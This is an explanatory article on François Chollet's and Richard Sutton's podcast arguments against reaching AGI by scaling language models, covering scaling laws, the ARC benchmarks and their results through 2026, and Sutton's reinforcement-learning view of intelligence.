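# François Chollet and Richard Sutton on the Dwarkesh Podcast: two cases against reaching AGI by scaling language models

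## The two interviews and the claim they disputed

François Chollet and Richard Sutton are AI researchers who argued, in separate interviews on the Dwarkesh Podcast, that large language models will not become artificial general intelligence (AGI) no matter how far companies scale them up. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on one. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, had already interviewed many AI researchers who were optimistic about LLMs. Chollet and Sutton reached similar conclusions through different arguments, and they define intelligence differently. Chollet defines it as the ability to master unfamiliar problems quickly from little data, while Sutton defines it as the ability to achieve goals.

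Patel published *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* on 11 June 2024. Programmers knew Chollet, who then worked at Google, for Keras, a software library for building neural networks. He had also designed ARC, a set of grid puzzles meant as an intelligence test for machines. Mike Knoop, co-founder of the software company Zapier, joined for the last half hour because he and Chollet were launching a million-dollar prize that day for solving ARC. Chollet told Patel that an LLM is a kind of memory, and that scaling it up makes it skilful at more tasks but no better at handling a task unlike anything in its training data. He still thought LLMs were useful, and said that scaling would keep paying off commercially. He left Google in November 2024 and now works at Ndea, a research company he founded with Knoop.

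The Sutton interview, *Richard Sutton – Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, followed on 26 September 2025. Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns which actions bring more reward by trying them and observing the results. He and Andrew Barto won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for that work. From 2017 to 2023 he helped lead a DeepMind office in Edmonton, Canada, and he later joined Keen Technologies, the programmer John Carmack's research firm. In July 2026 he and his former student Khurram Javed left Keen to start Oak Lab, which works on systems that learn while they run, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (2026). In the interview, Sutton objected that LLMs imitate what people say instead of learning from the results of their own actions.

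Patel argued against both guests, partly as an exercise. He told Chollet and Knoop that he had been playing devil's advocate, and admitted that he found the usual excuses for LLMs' weak ARC results "somewhat contrived". With Sutton, he set out to represent the view that an LLM could be the foundation for learning from experience.

### How developers make and use a language model

The first and largest phase is pre-training. Software splits a huge body of text, most of it human writing, into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model takes in a stretch of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next in the text. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

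Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model produces many attempts at a task, and a grader scores them. The grader may be a set of software tests, a program that checks mathematical answers or a second model that predicts human ratings. The training program changes the weights again, this time to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use this phase to teach models to follow instructions and, since late 2024, to reason at length before they answer.

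Then the developer fixes the weights and releases the model. The released model produces one token at a time, adding each to its input. It can use new information in that input, such as a manual or a few examples, and researchers call this in-context learning. The weights don't change, so the model keeps none of that information once the input is gone. Both men object to this. Chollet told Patel that a frozen model "is not actually learning anything on the fly". Sutton made the same complaint, that "the weights never change", in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast interview about Oak Lab.

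The case for scaling began with pre-training, where researchers can measure progress with a single number, the loss. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next, averaged over a test text. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, the loss on it is 0.69, and at nine tenths it is 0.11. A scaling law measures how the loss falls as developers add parameters, data and compute. For compute the law has roughly the form

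L(C) ≈ a · C^(−b)

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training and a and b are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of Anthropic, led the 2020 study that made these laws famous. It put b at about 0.05, so that ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11 per cent. The curve was regular enough for companies to plan very large investments around it.

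Chollet described scaling laws to Patel as a relation between compute and benchmark scores, and asked what the benchmarks measure. The 2020 laws describe loss rather than benchmark scores, but his question applies to loss too. A model with lower loss predicts text better, but showing that better prediction leads to general intelligence requires a further argument.

### The narrow claim and the broad claim

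People who say "scaling" will lead to AGI can mean two things. The narrow scaling claim is that more pre-training data, parameters and compute are enough. The broad scaling claim is that pre-trained LLMs are the right base, to which developers can add reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and tools.

Patel mostly defended the broad claim. He told Chollet that many scaling enthusiasts already agreed that scale alone was not enough. They expected to add some form of deliberate reasoning, perhaps through RL, and thought this would be fairly straightforward because pre-training had already produced many useful representations. He told Sutton that most future compute would probably go into learning from experience, and asked why an LLM could not be the place to start.

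Much of Chollet's criticism concerns the narrow claim. His description of a growing database of patterns, which becomes more useful without becoming more intelligent, applies to pre-training. When Patel put the broad claim to him, Chollet argued instead about difficulty. He said that the part enthusiasts planned to add later was "the important part" and that nobody yet knew how to build it, whereas the memory was the easy part. He also wanted to arrange the pieces differently, with a search through possible programs as the outer structure and deep learning inside it to suggest where to look. But he twice allowed that Patel's version was an empirical question. Sutton rejected the broad claim itself. Asked whether imitating human text gives a model a good starting point for learning from experience, he answered "No", because nothing in pre-training defines a right action. Since their objections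 differ, evidence can count heavily against one man's position without refuting the other's.

The same result can also refute the narrow claim and support the broad one. In December 2026 Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compared pre-training loss with overall capability. The Japanese site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), collected his approximate figures for four OpenAI models, where a higher index means a more capable model:

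| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI made GPT-4.5 by enlarging pre-training, and made o1 and o3 by using RL to teach models to reason at length. Better pre-training put GPT-4.5 ten points above GPT-4o. RL put o1 more than fifteen points above GPT-4o with no improvement in loss, and o3 beat GPT-4.5 from a weaker base. Pre-training alone therefore doesn't determine how capable a model is. The same table also fits the broad claim, since OpenAI got the extra points by adding a phase of training to an ordinary pre-trained LLM. Four models are little evidence of whether either route leads to AGI, and a defender of the narrow claim could still hope for more from a much larger GPT-4.5.

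The timing of progress also fits the broad claim. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on a similar index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. That roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of RL, although the timing is weaker evidence than the comparison of o1 with GPT-4o.

### What scaling has meant in practice

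Even within pre-training, companies did more than add compute. Kaplan wrote that model capabilities have grown in recent years mainly through algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than bigger training runs. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outside estimates for GPT-4, released in March 2023, are around 2 × 10^25, so these Claude models used at most about five times the compute of a far less capable model from three years earlier. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

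Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. Over two years that is a factor of 36, so a result that once took 10^26 operations would take fewer than 3 × 10^24. The figure depends a good deal on the method. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older estimate of about threefold a year for pre-training. Its own estimate, which includes later phases of training, is 16 to 60 times a year for developers catching up with a level that others have already reached.

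Better data may account for much of this. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every pairing of the public model designs and public text collections of 2019 to 2025. Over those years, better data raised efficiency 12-fold and better model designs raised it 3.7-fold. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than 10^26, and they tested the models on fairly easy questions, so the split at the frontier could be quite different.

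All this counts against the narrow claim, since the companies did more than add data and compute. It supports Chollet less than it might seem to, because he told Patel that anything beyond local generalisation would need "a different type of model", and the gains Kaplan describes came from improving the existing type.

Pre-training is also still producing gains. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argued that most AI methods only harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. In support, he published the company's loss figures since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line to these figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times faster. According to overfeed.news'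 *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki wrote that groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model whose loss was about 0.76. Kaplan's article, a reply to Pachocki, objected among other things that loss does not measure what RL adds. Both scientists accept the broad claim but disagree about which phase of training deserves the attention.

### The puzzles

Chollet designed ARC, whose first version is now called ARC-AGI-1, as a test on which a large memory would be of little use. Its tasks use small coloured grids, which a computer receives as digits from 0 to 9. Each task shows a few pairs of input and output grids. The solver has to work out the rule from these pairs, apply it to a new input and get every cell of the output right. The tasks draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic notions a small child has, such as objects, counting,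 symmetry and simple physics. Chollet tried to make the rule of every task new, though he conceded to Patel that some tasks resemble one another.

The following puzzle is not from ARC but has the same form:

```
            Input         Output

Pair 1      0 3 0 0       0 3 3 3
            0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0
            6 0 0 0       6 6 6 6

Pair 2      0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0
            2 0 5 0       2 2 5 5
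            0 0 0 8       0 0 0 8

Test        0 4 0 0 7     ?
            1 0 0 0 0
            0 0 9 0 3
```

Zero stands for an empty cell and every other digit for a colour. A first guess might be that a coloured cell fills its whole row. The 6 in the first pair fits, but the cell to the left of the 3 stays empty, so colour must spread only to the right. It might then spread all the way to the edge. The second pair rules that out, because the 2 stops when it reaches the 5. The rule is that each coloured cell spreads to the right until it meets another coloured cell or the edge of the grid. The rows of the answer are therefore 0 4 4 4 7, then 1 1 1 1 1, then 0 0 9 9 3. A short Python function does the same:

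```python
def solve(grid):
    result = []
    for row in grid:
        colour, new_row = 0, []
        for cell in row:
            if cell != 0:
                colour = cell
            new_row.append(colour)
        result.append(new_row)
    return result
```

Patel objected that the format is unfair to a language model, which receives a string of digits where a person sees a picture. The objection has some merit. In the puzzle above, the colour spreads along a row, and neighbouring cells in a row are also neighbours in the string. If the colour spread downwards, a person would find the rule just as easy, but each cell would be a full row's length away from the next one in the string. Chollet replied that the grids are small and LLMs are good at sequences. He said an LLM trained on some of the tasks would solve slight variations of them without trouble, so reading the grid could not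 be the main obstacle.

The rules of the ARC Prize made it a poor test of scaling in either sense. Knoop and Chollet offered $500,000 to the first team to reach 85 per cent, if the team made its solution public. Entries had 12 hours to solve 100 hidden tasks, or about seven minutes a task, on a single older graphics processor with no internet connection. These limits kept out the largest models of the day. Patel said he would rather see what those models could do with good software around them, and Chollet agreed that this was an open question.

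Chollet was more confident about where the difficulty lay. LLMs in 2024 could already write a function like the one above from a plain statement of the rule, but he thought they could not work out the rule from two pairs of grids.

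## Chollet on skill and intelligence, and how AI has since done on his test

Chollet's explanation was that an LLM retrieves solutions rather than constructing them. He called it an "interpolative memory". Pre-training fits an enormous curve to a body of text, and the model answers by reading values off the curve, including values between the training examples. In his account, the curve holds a bank of small programs, such as the steps for one type of algebra problem, and the model retrieves the one that fits the prompt. His example was the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. LLMs could handle shifts of three or five, he said, because those are common online, but failed at nine. A model that had learned the general procedure would handle a shift of nine as well as a shift of three.

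He added that no training set can cover everything a system will meet, because the world changes every day and there are infinitely many possible tasks. A model trained on millions of them has still seen "zero percent" of the total. Insects get by on behaviour fixed in their genes, and Chollet argued that if human life were as predictable as theirs, evolution would have given people a fixed program too, and they would not need intelligence. In his view, a bigger memory makes a system more skilled at known kinds of task but not more intelligent.

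Patel accepted that the world changes. He disputed the first step, that fetching stored programs is all an LLM does.

### Intelligence as efficiency

The distinction between skill and intelligence comes from Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs his tests, sums up the paper's definition as "skill-acquisition efficiency on unknown tasks". The paper's formula has a ratio at its core:

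intelligence ≈ generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it takes in while learning the task. Generalisation difficulty is how far the final problems go beyond what the system practised on. The full formula averages this ratio over many tasks and gives more weight to the more valuable ones.

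Suppose two systems get the same score on a set of puzzles, and each starts with 1 unit of relevant knowledge. System A gains 1 more unit from a few examples and faces puzzles of difficulty 10, so its ratio of difficulty to knowledge is 10 / (1 + 1) = 5. System B first gains 19 units by practising on a million similar puzzles. The practice also makes the test less novel for B, so the difficulty drops to 2 and its ratio is 2 / (1 + 19) = 0.1. By this measure, A is fifty times as intelligent as B, although their scores are equal.

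The numbers are invented, and nobody can work out the real ones for an LLM, because the paper defines its quantities through the length of the shortest program that solves a task, which no general method can compute. ARC is a practical substitute. It is designed to keep priors and experience small for everyone, so that the score alone is some evidence of intelligence.

### Patel's objections

Patel brought up GSM8K, a set of school maths problems on which the models of 2024 scored about 95 per cent. One problem gives the fractions of a class of 30 who are 11, 12 and 13 years old and asks how many pupils are none of these ages. Patel suggested that a model has to reason to solve it. Chollet answered that "reasoning" can mean two things. A system can recognise the type of problem, fetch a stored template and put in the new numbers, or it can build a new program from pieces of old ones when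 no template fits. He thought GSM8K needed only templates. Patel pointed out that children also spend years drilling algebra. Chollet agreed that people rely on memory much of the time, but said they can go beyond it.

Patel's best example was Gemini 1.5, a Google model that learned to translate a language from a grammar book and dictionary in its prompt. The language has fewer than 200 living speakers and was not in the model's training data. Chollet assumed that the model had found a template in that data and reused it. He said that if pre-training taught models to learn new things efficiently, they would do well on ARC, where each puzzle is far simpler than a language.

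Chollet and Patel also discussed grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, starts to get new examples right. Patel thought this showed that networks can move from memorising to generalising, and that larger ones might learn increasingly general skills. Chollet agreed that compression leads to generalisation, because a network with limited capacity has to express new programs in terms of old ones. But he held that a network that fits a curve to its data can only generalise locally, to cases close to that data.

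Finally, Patel argued that LLMs might sit low on the same scale as people. He noted that human scores on reasoning tests vary widely, and that the models of the time had far fewer parameters than a brain has synapses. Chollet replied that differences in human intelligence are mostly genetic, and that no amount of training data would turn an ordinary person into Einstein. He concluded that AI needed a better architecture. The reply is weaker than it sounds, because people of different ability have brains with the same basic design, and Patel could agree that some start out better wired. Chollet also accepted Patel's suggestion that LLMs cover the earliest part of a spectrum.

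Patel complained that whenever a model handled something new, Chollet called it interpolation. Chollet answered that interpolation cannot deal with every kind of novelty, or LLMs would already be AGI. This answer doesn't give a way to tell whether a model has done more than interpolate in a given case. In practice he kept citing ARC, which makes later ARC results unusually important to his argument.

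### Program search guided by deep learning

Chollet's remedy was program synthesis, in which a computer combines simple operations, such as rotating or recolouring a shape, until it finds a program that turns every example input into the right output. Two or three examples can be enough. But with 150 operations there are about 76 billion five-step programs, and each further step multiplies that by 150. Chollet wanted a neural network to suggest the next step, much as a chess player uses intuition to pick a few moves worth calculating. If the network narrowed each step to five options, only 3,125 five-step programs would be left.

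Chollet saw a step in this direction in the work of Jack Cole, whose system then held the ARC record. Patel said it scored 35 per cent with a model of only 240 million parameters. Cole pre-trained the model on millions of generated ARC-style puzzles. Before answering each test puzzle, the system trained a copy of the model on that puzzle's examples. Chollet said that without this test-time fine-tuning the score would be 1 or 2 per cent. He described the approach as a form of program synthesis, in which the model makes shallow combinations of pieces from a huge library of programs. Hand-written program search, which made deep combinations of 100 to 200 operations, scored nearly as well. He expected the winning method to lie between the two.

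The Decoder, an AI news site, has described a later version of the plan, which Chollet is pursuing at Ndea. The system would save each useful abstraction it discovers in a library, so later searches could start from better parts.

### What he said would change his mind

Chollet told Patel that he would need to see "a critical mass of cases" in which a model adapts on the fly to something new relative to its training data. Patel asked whether 80 per cent on ARC would put LLMs on track for AGI. Chollet said "Quite possibly, yes", provided that nobody had trained the model to anticipate the test. He said a developer could always cheat with enough generated puzzles. He considered it fair to do some training on ARC-like material and to let the model write and run code. He was "pretty skeptical" that an LLM would reach 80 per cent within a year.

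Chollet also predicted that the number of software engineers would grow over the five years to June 2029. Patel had asked whether AI might automate all remote programming work in that time. Chollet reasoned that engineers constantly face new problems, which LLMs could not solve. The forecast could come true even if his reasoning is wrong, because cheaper software may raise the demand for people to specify and supervise it.

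### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The first good result from a general-purpose LLM came within days. Patel said in the interview that two friends had just reached 25 per cent on ARC's public tasks by prompting Claude Opus. One of them, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, soon got 50 per cent with GPT-4o. He used it for a program search, having it write about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle and keeping those that reproduced the example outputs. The public tasks are on the internet, so some of them may have been in the model's training data.

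On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced a breakthrough by OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which scored 75.7 per cent on tasks that the foundation keeps off the internet, and 87.5 per cent with far more computing power, at about $4,500 a task. Six months earlier, Chollet had doubted that he would see 80 per cent within a year. OpenAI had trained o3 partly on ARC's public training tasks, which his rules allowed in moderation. A year after o3's result, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 per cent for under $12 a task.

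The foundation treated o3 as a real change, writing in March 2025 that ARC had detected the moment "when AI moved beyond pure memorization" (ARC Prize, 2025). Chollet did not credit pre-training with this change. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, he said pre-training "has plateaued on true generalization" (Chollet, 2025). GPT-4.5's poor performance on ARC, despite its larger pre-training, gave his view some support.

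ARC-AGI-2, released that same month, uses harder puzzles in the same format. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten members of the public tried each task, and at least two of them solved it. The best entry in the 2025 competition, which had to run offline on limited hardware, scored 24 per cent at $0.20 a task, by ARC Prize's figures. Companies not bound by those limits were already scoring much higher. In December 2025 the start-up Poetiq got 75 per cent on the public tasks for under $8 each, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). Poetiq had GPT-5.2 write a program for each puzzle, run it and correct its mistakes.

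By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 98.5 per cent on the first test and 95.8 per cent on the second. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the offline competition in December with 91.25 per cent on the private tasks, and that three other teams passed 85 per cent. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls Chen's win the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

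Program search without any neural network has scored much lower. Case and Danger built such a system, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It got 13.33 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, at a tiny fraction of a cent per task. Combined with the neural system that won in 2025, it reached 31.53 per cent on the competition leaderboard, which uses different tasks. This fits Chollet's view that program search and neural networks complement each other, but the systems that nearly solved the test relied on much stronger LLMs.

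### ARC-AGI-3 and the dispute over the harness

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan. Humans can solve all of them. The score falls with the square of the ratio between the number of actions the player takes and the number a person takes. As eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* explains, an AI that needs 100 steps where a person needs 10 gets 1 per cent. The leading models' launch scores, all below 0.4 per cent, therefore do not show how many levels they completed. One critic argued that the foundation had designed the scoring to produce low numbers.

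A bigger dispute concerned the harness, the software around the model that controls what it sees, remembers and can use. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps the notes a model writes for itself but discards its reasoning after each action. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported much better results for GPT-5.6 Sol when the model kept its reasoning between actions and summarised old material instead of dropping it. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a common set-up without providers' own settings keeps comparisons fair.

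Chollet had objected at the launch that models do well only when people build elaborate software around them, and that the intelligence then comes from those people. This is a good objection to software that includes hints about the games, but OpenAI's had none. In kibae's Hacker News thread *GPT-6 Astra*, an OpenAI employee who worked on the July article said the settings were the defaults in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. A person playing the games also remembers what they were thinking a moment ago.

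OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best scores on the foundation's unpublished games were 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, for about $26,000, and 99.9 per cent with the provider's harness, for about $19,000. OpenAI compared the 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the fair comparison was between 62.7 and 7.8 per cent, both from the standard harness. The OpenAI employee estimated that Sol would have scored about 30 per cent with the provider's harness, so Astra scored much higher than Sol with either harness.

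The table's scores are percentages from ARC Prize, Faisal, The Decoder and, for the launch, Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2 | 30.2 |
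| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3 | 100 |

GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the provider's harness, even with no extra reasoning effort. Its score with the standard harness ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent, depending on the effort setting. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the model losing track of earlier work, and less from it being unable to find the rules.

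ARC Prize also compared Astra with about 500 members of the public. The baseline for each level was the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it could complete the games.

### Two readings of the results

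LLM-based systems arguably did what Chollet said they could not do, but they arguably did it by adding the adaptation he said was missing. Both readings have some merit, because he made several claims in 2024 and some have held up better than others.

His criticism of models that answer straight from memory has held up well. Such models did badly on ARC, and scores rose when developers let them reason, write and test programs, or train on a puzzle's examples. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that looks much like the search Chollet asked for. Several copies of an open LLM write and test programs for each puzzle, and another revises their answers. It scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the agents keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, and they scored 75.56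 per cent.

Chollet was wrong about how hard the missing part would be to build, and probably about the kind of model it needed. Developers built o3 in the way described by the broad scaling claim, which Patel had put to him. In Frieder's system the language model directs the search, which reverses the arrangement Chollet wanted. The agents also didn't train any weights on the test games. Astra's score of 99.9 per cent is even harder for him to explain, because that harness gave the model no tools for running code. Astra worked out the rules of each game within its input and reasoning, using a compact algebraic notation that it made up as it went along. Chollet could call this program synthesis, but he would then have to accept that an LLM can do it.

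His condition about training is harder to check. In 2025 ARC Prize found signs that developers had trained models on ARC data. One model's reasoning used the right colours for ARC's digits, although the prompt never mentioned colours. In February 2026 Chollet predicted that ARC-AGI-3 scores would "go up fast" if the big labs targeted it, according to a post quoted in a Hacker News discussion started by intenex. Keeping the test games secret prevents a model from memorising them, but a company could still train on thousands of similar games. The action count would not reveal this training, since it covers only what happens inside the game. Chollet's ratio also counts everything a system learned beforehand, so Astra could use fewer actions than people and still score lower on his 2019 definition. The same would be true of any model with vast relevant training, however well it adapted, so the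 definition is of limited use for predicting what such a model will be able to do.

Chollet had expected models to saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about a year. After Astra did it in six months, a commenter in kibae's thread quoted him as saying progress was "about 2x faster than I anticipated" and would surprise many people. The foundation called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but not AGI, because the test's games are small and closed, with fixed rules and goals.

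Critics say Chollet changes the test whenever AI passes it. In the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, one user predicted in March 2026 that Chollet would accuse the companies of gaming the third version and release a fourth. Another replied that Chollet had always meant to keep making benchmarks. The record supports the reply. Chollet told Patel in 2024, six months before o3, that ARC had flaws and that a second version was coming, and the foundation said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

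But the next version, ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal reports is due in early 2027, will test the ability to create new ideas instead of applying known ones. Ordinary people could solve the first three tests, so a machine that failed them clearly lacked something most humans have. Many people would struggle to invent something new on demand. Unless the foundation shows that ordinary people can do the new tasks, a low score will be weaker evidence that AI falls short of human intelligence.

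## Sutton on learning from experience, and the replies

Sutton takes his definition of intelligence from John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". McCarthy called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". By this definition, a system with no goal may behave in complicated ways but is not intelligent. Patel suggested that an LLM has a goal, to predict the next token. Sutton didn't count that as a goal, because the prediction doesn't affect which token arrives.

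### Why he thinks imitation is a bad start

Patel said that LLMs must have built good models of the world to predict so much text. Sutton answered that people have models of the world, and LLMs copy what people say. He thinks learning to predict what a person would say about an event is different from learning to predict the event.

He also objected that an LLM in use gets no signal of what it should have said. Pre-training shows it what people wrote in various situations but gives it no standard for judging its own answers. Sutton therefore denied that pre-training provides prior knowledge to build on. Prior knowledge is an early belief about some truth, which later experience can correct, and he saw nothing in an LLM's set-up that could serve as that truth.

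Patel pointed out that a model, when asked, can predict what a user is likely to say next. Sutton replied that the model would answer the question but would not be surprised if the user then said something else. By surprise he meant a change in the system caused by the error. Patel brought up reasoning models, which often identify a failing approach to a problem and try another. Sutton didn't accept this as the kind of change he meant.

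Sutton's claim that LLMs don't predict how the world will respond is weak. Their training text includes both sides of conversations, and computer commands followed by their results, and pre-training adjusts the weights whenever the model predicts this text badly. He is right that the weights stop changing after release, so what a model learns after that doesn't last. But it can still adjust to results within a task, as GPT-6 Astra did when it worked out the rules of unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games.

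Sutton's complaint about goals also applies mainly to pre-training. Reinforcement learning gives a model a reward, and so a standard of right and wrong. When Patel mentioned that an LLM had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton conceded that in mathematics such systems "can have a goal to find the proof". Developers train models to pass software tests in much the same way, so his concession probably applies to programming too.

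### The bitter lesson

Many supporters of scaling cite Sutton's own essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In it, he concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", because computation keeps getting cheaper. A researcher with a fixed amount of computation does best by building in human knowledge, such as a chess master's rules of thumb. But within a few years far more computation becomes available, and general methods such as search and learning overtake the hand-built system. DeepMind's Go programs followed this pattern. AlphaGo learned partly from human games, and its successor AlphaZero beat it after learning only by playing against itself.

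Sutton thinks LLMs are an example of the bitter lesson. They use a general learning method that takes advantage of enormous amounts of computation, and they mastered language, a field once dominated by hand-written rules. But they also depend on a limited supply of human text. Because experience doesn't run out, he expects systems that learn from it to overtake LLMs, which would make LLMs another case of a method that lost out under the same lesson.

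When Patel asked why learning from experience couldn't begin with an LLM, Sutton agreed that in principle it could. In practice, he said, it "has always turned out to be bad", because researchers become attached to the human knowledge and neglect the methods that scale. He admitted that this explanation was speculative, and later said that the bitter lesson describes one period of history and need not hold for the next 70 years. His reply is a reasonable warning about how researchers behave, but not much of an argument that an LLM can't be the starting point.

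### Learning from a stream

In April 2025, Sutton and David Silver, a former student of his who led the work on AlphaGo, described the alternative in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They wanted agents that learn over long lives, act directly on their surroundings and receive rewards based on measurable results instead of human opinions of their plans. One of their main examples was AlphaProof, a DeepMind mathematics system that started from about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more through RL. The example fits Patel's position better than Sutton's, since AlphaProof started with human knowledge, which doesn't seem to have held it back.

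Sutton described an agent's life to Patel as a stream of sensation, action and reward. The agent's task is to change its actions so that more reward comes. All its knowledge is about the stream, such as what will happen if it does a certain thing, so it can check that knowledge by watching what happens next. The reward depends on the agent. It might be winning for a chess program or nuts for a squirrel, and Sutton would add some reward for understanding the environment better. He divides the agent into four parts:

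- The policy chooses what to do in the current situation.
- The value function predicts how much reward lies ahead and gives it as a number.
- Perception turns raw sensation into a sense of where the agent is now.
- The transition model predicts what each action will lead to. It covers physics, but also things like how to get from California to Edmonton.

The value function matters most when rewards are rare. It learns by temporal-difference learning, a method Sutton developed in the 1980s, which corrects each prediction using the next one:

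V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the value of the present situation, V(s′) is the value of the next one, and r is any reward received in between. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and the step size α controls how large each correction is.

Suppose a chess program gets a reward of 1 for winning and nothing otherwise. It values a position at 0.50, captures a piece and values the new position at 0.70. The game isn't over, so r is 0. With no discounting (γ = 1) and a step size of 0.1, the new value of the earlier position is

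0.50 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.70 − 0.50) = 0.52

The program has learned something before the game ends. The rise in value also makes the policy more likely to choose that capture again. If this happened ten times and the later position stayed at 0.70, the earlier one would reach about 0.63. If 0.70 was too high, later defeats would lower it, and the earlier value would then fall too. Sutton thinks a person building a company over ten years learns the same way, because each sign of progress raises the expected payoff and rewards the steps that led to it.

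A released LLM could also take the successful capture into account for the rest of the game. But its weights would not change, so in a new game with an empty input it would evaluate the first position exactly as before.

Patel doubted that reward could give a new employee enough information to learn what every client likes and how the company works. Sutton answered with what he and his colleagues call the big world hypothesis, that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, since it contains many other agents. Developers therefore can't teach an agent everything in advance, and the agent has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. When Patel pressed him on how an agent could take in so much, Sutton said that most learning doesn't come from reward, because the transition model learns from everything the agent senses.

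The big world hypothesis is hard to deny, and Chollet had made a similar point about training sets. It shows that a useful agent must learn on the job, but not that its weights must change, since a file of notes can hold a client's preferences. In his 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton gave a better reason for changing the weights. An LLM forms its concepts while its weights are changing, and he wants an agent to keep forming new ones throughout its life.

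### Children and squirrels

Patel argued that people begin by imitating too, since children copy their parents' sounds and words before they understand them. Sutton flatly disagreed, saying that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone giving them examples of the right muscle movements. Khurram Javed, his co-founder at Oak Lab, later used the word "Paris" to make the same point. If Javed moved his mouth exactly as Sutton does, a different sound would come out, so each speaker has to find the right movements by trial and error. Sutton dismissed school as an exception that comes late, and said no theory of learning should start from it.

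As a harder case, Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that nobody can work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely. The method has too many steps, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed but called such copying a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that people share with other animals. He thought that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel objected that no squirrel has gone to the moon or made a semiconductor, the kind of abilities AI researchers want to reproduce. A commenter in the forum thread *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* thought the two were talking past each other because Patel had scientists and engineers in mind and Sutton had infants.

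Sutton's point about muscles is good, but it doesn't apply to LLMs. An infant can't learn to speak purely by copying because it never sees the movements it has to produce. An LLM has to produce text, and its training data contains trillions of examples of it.

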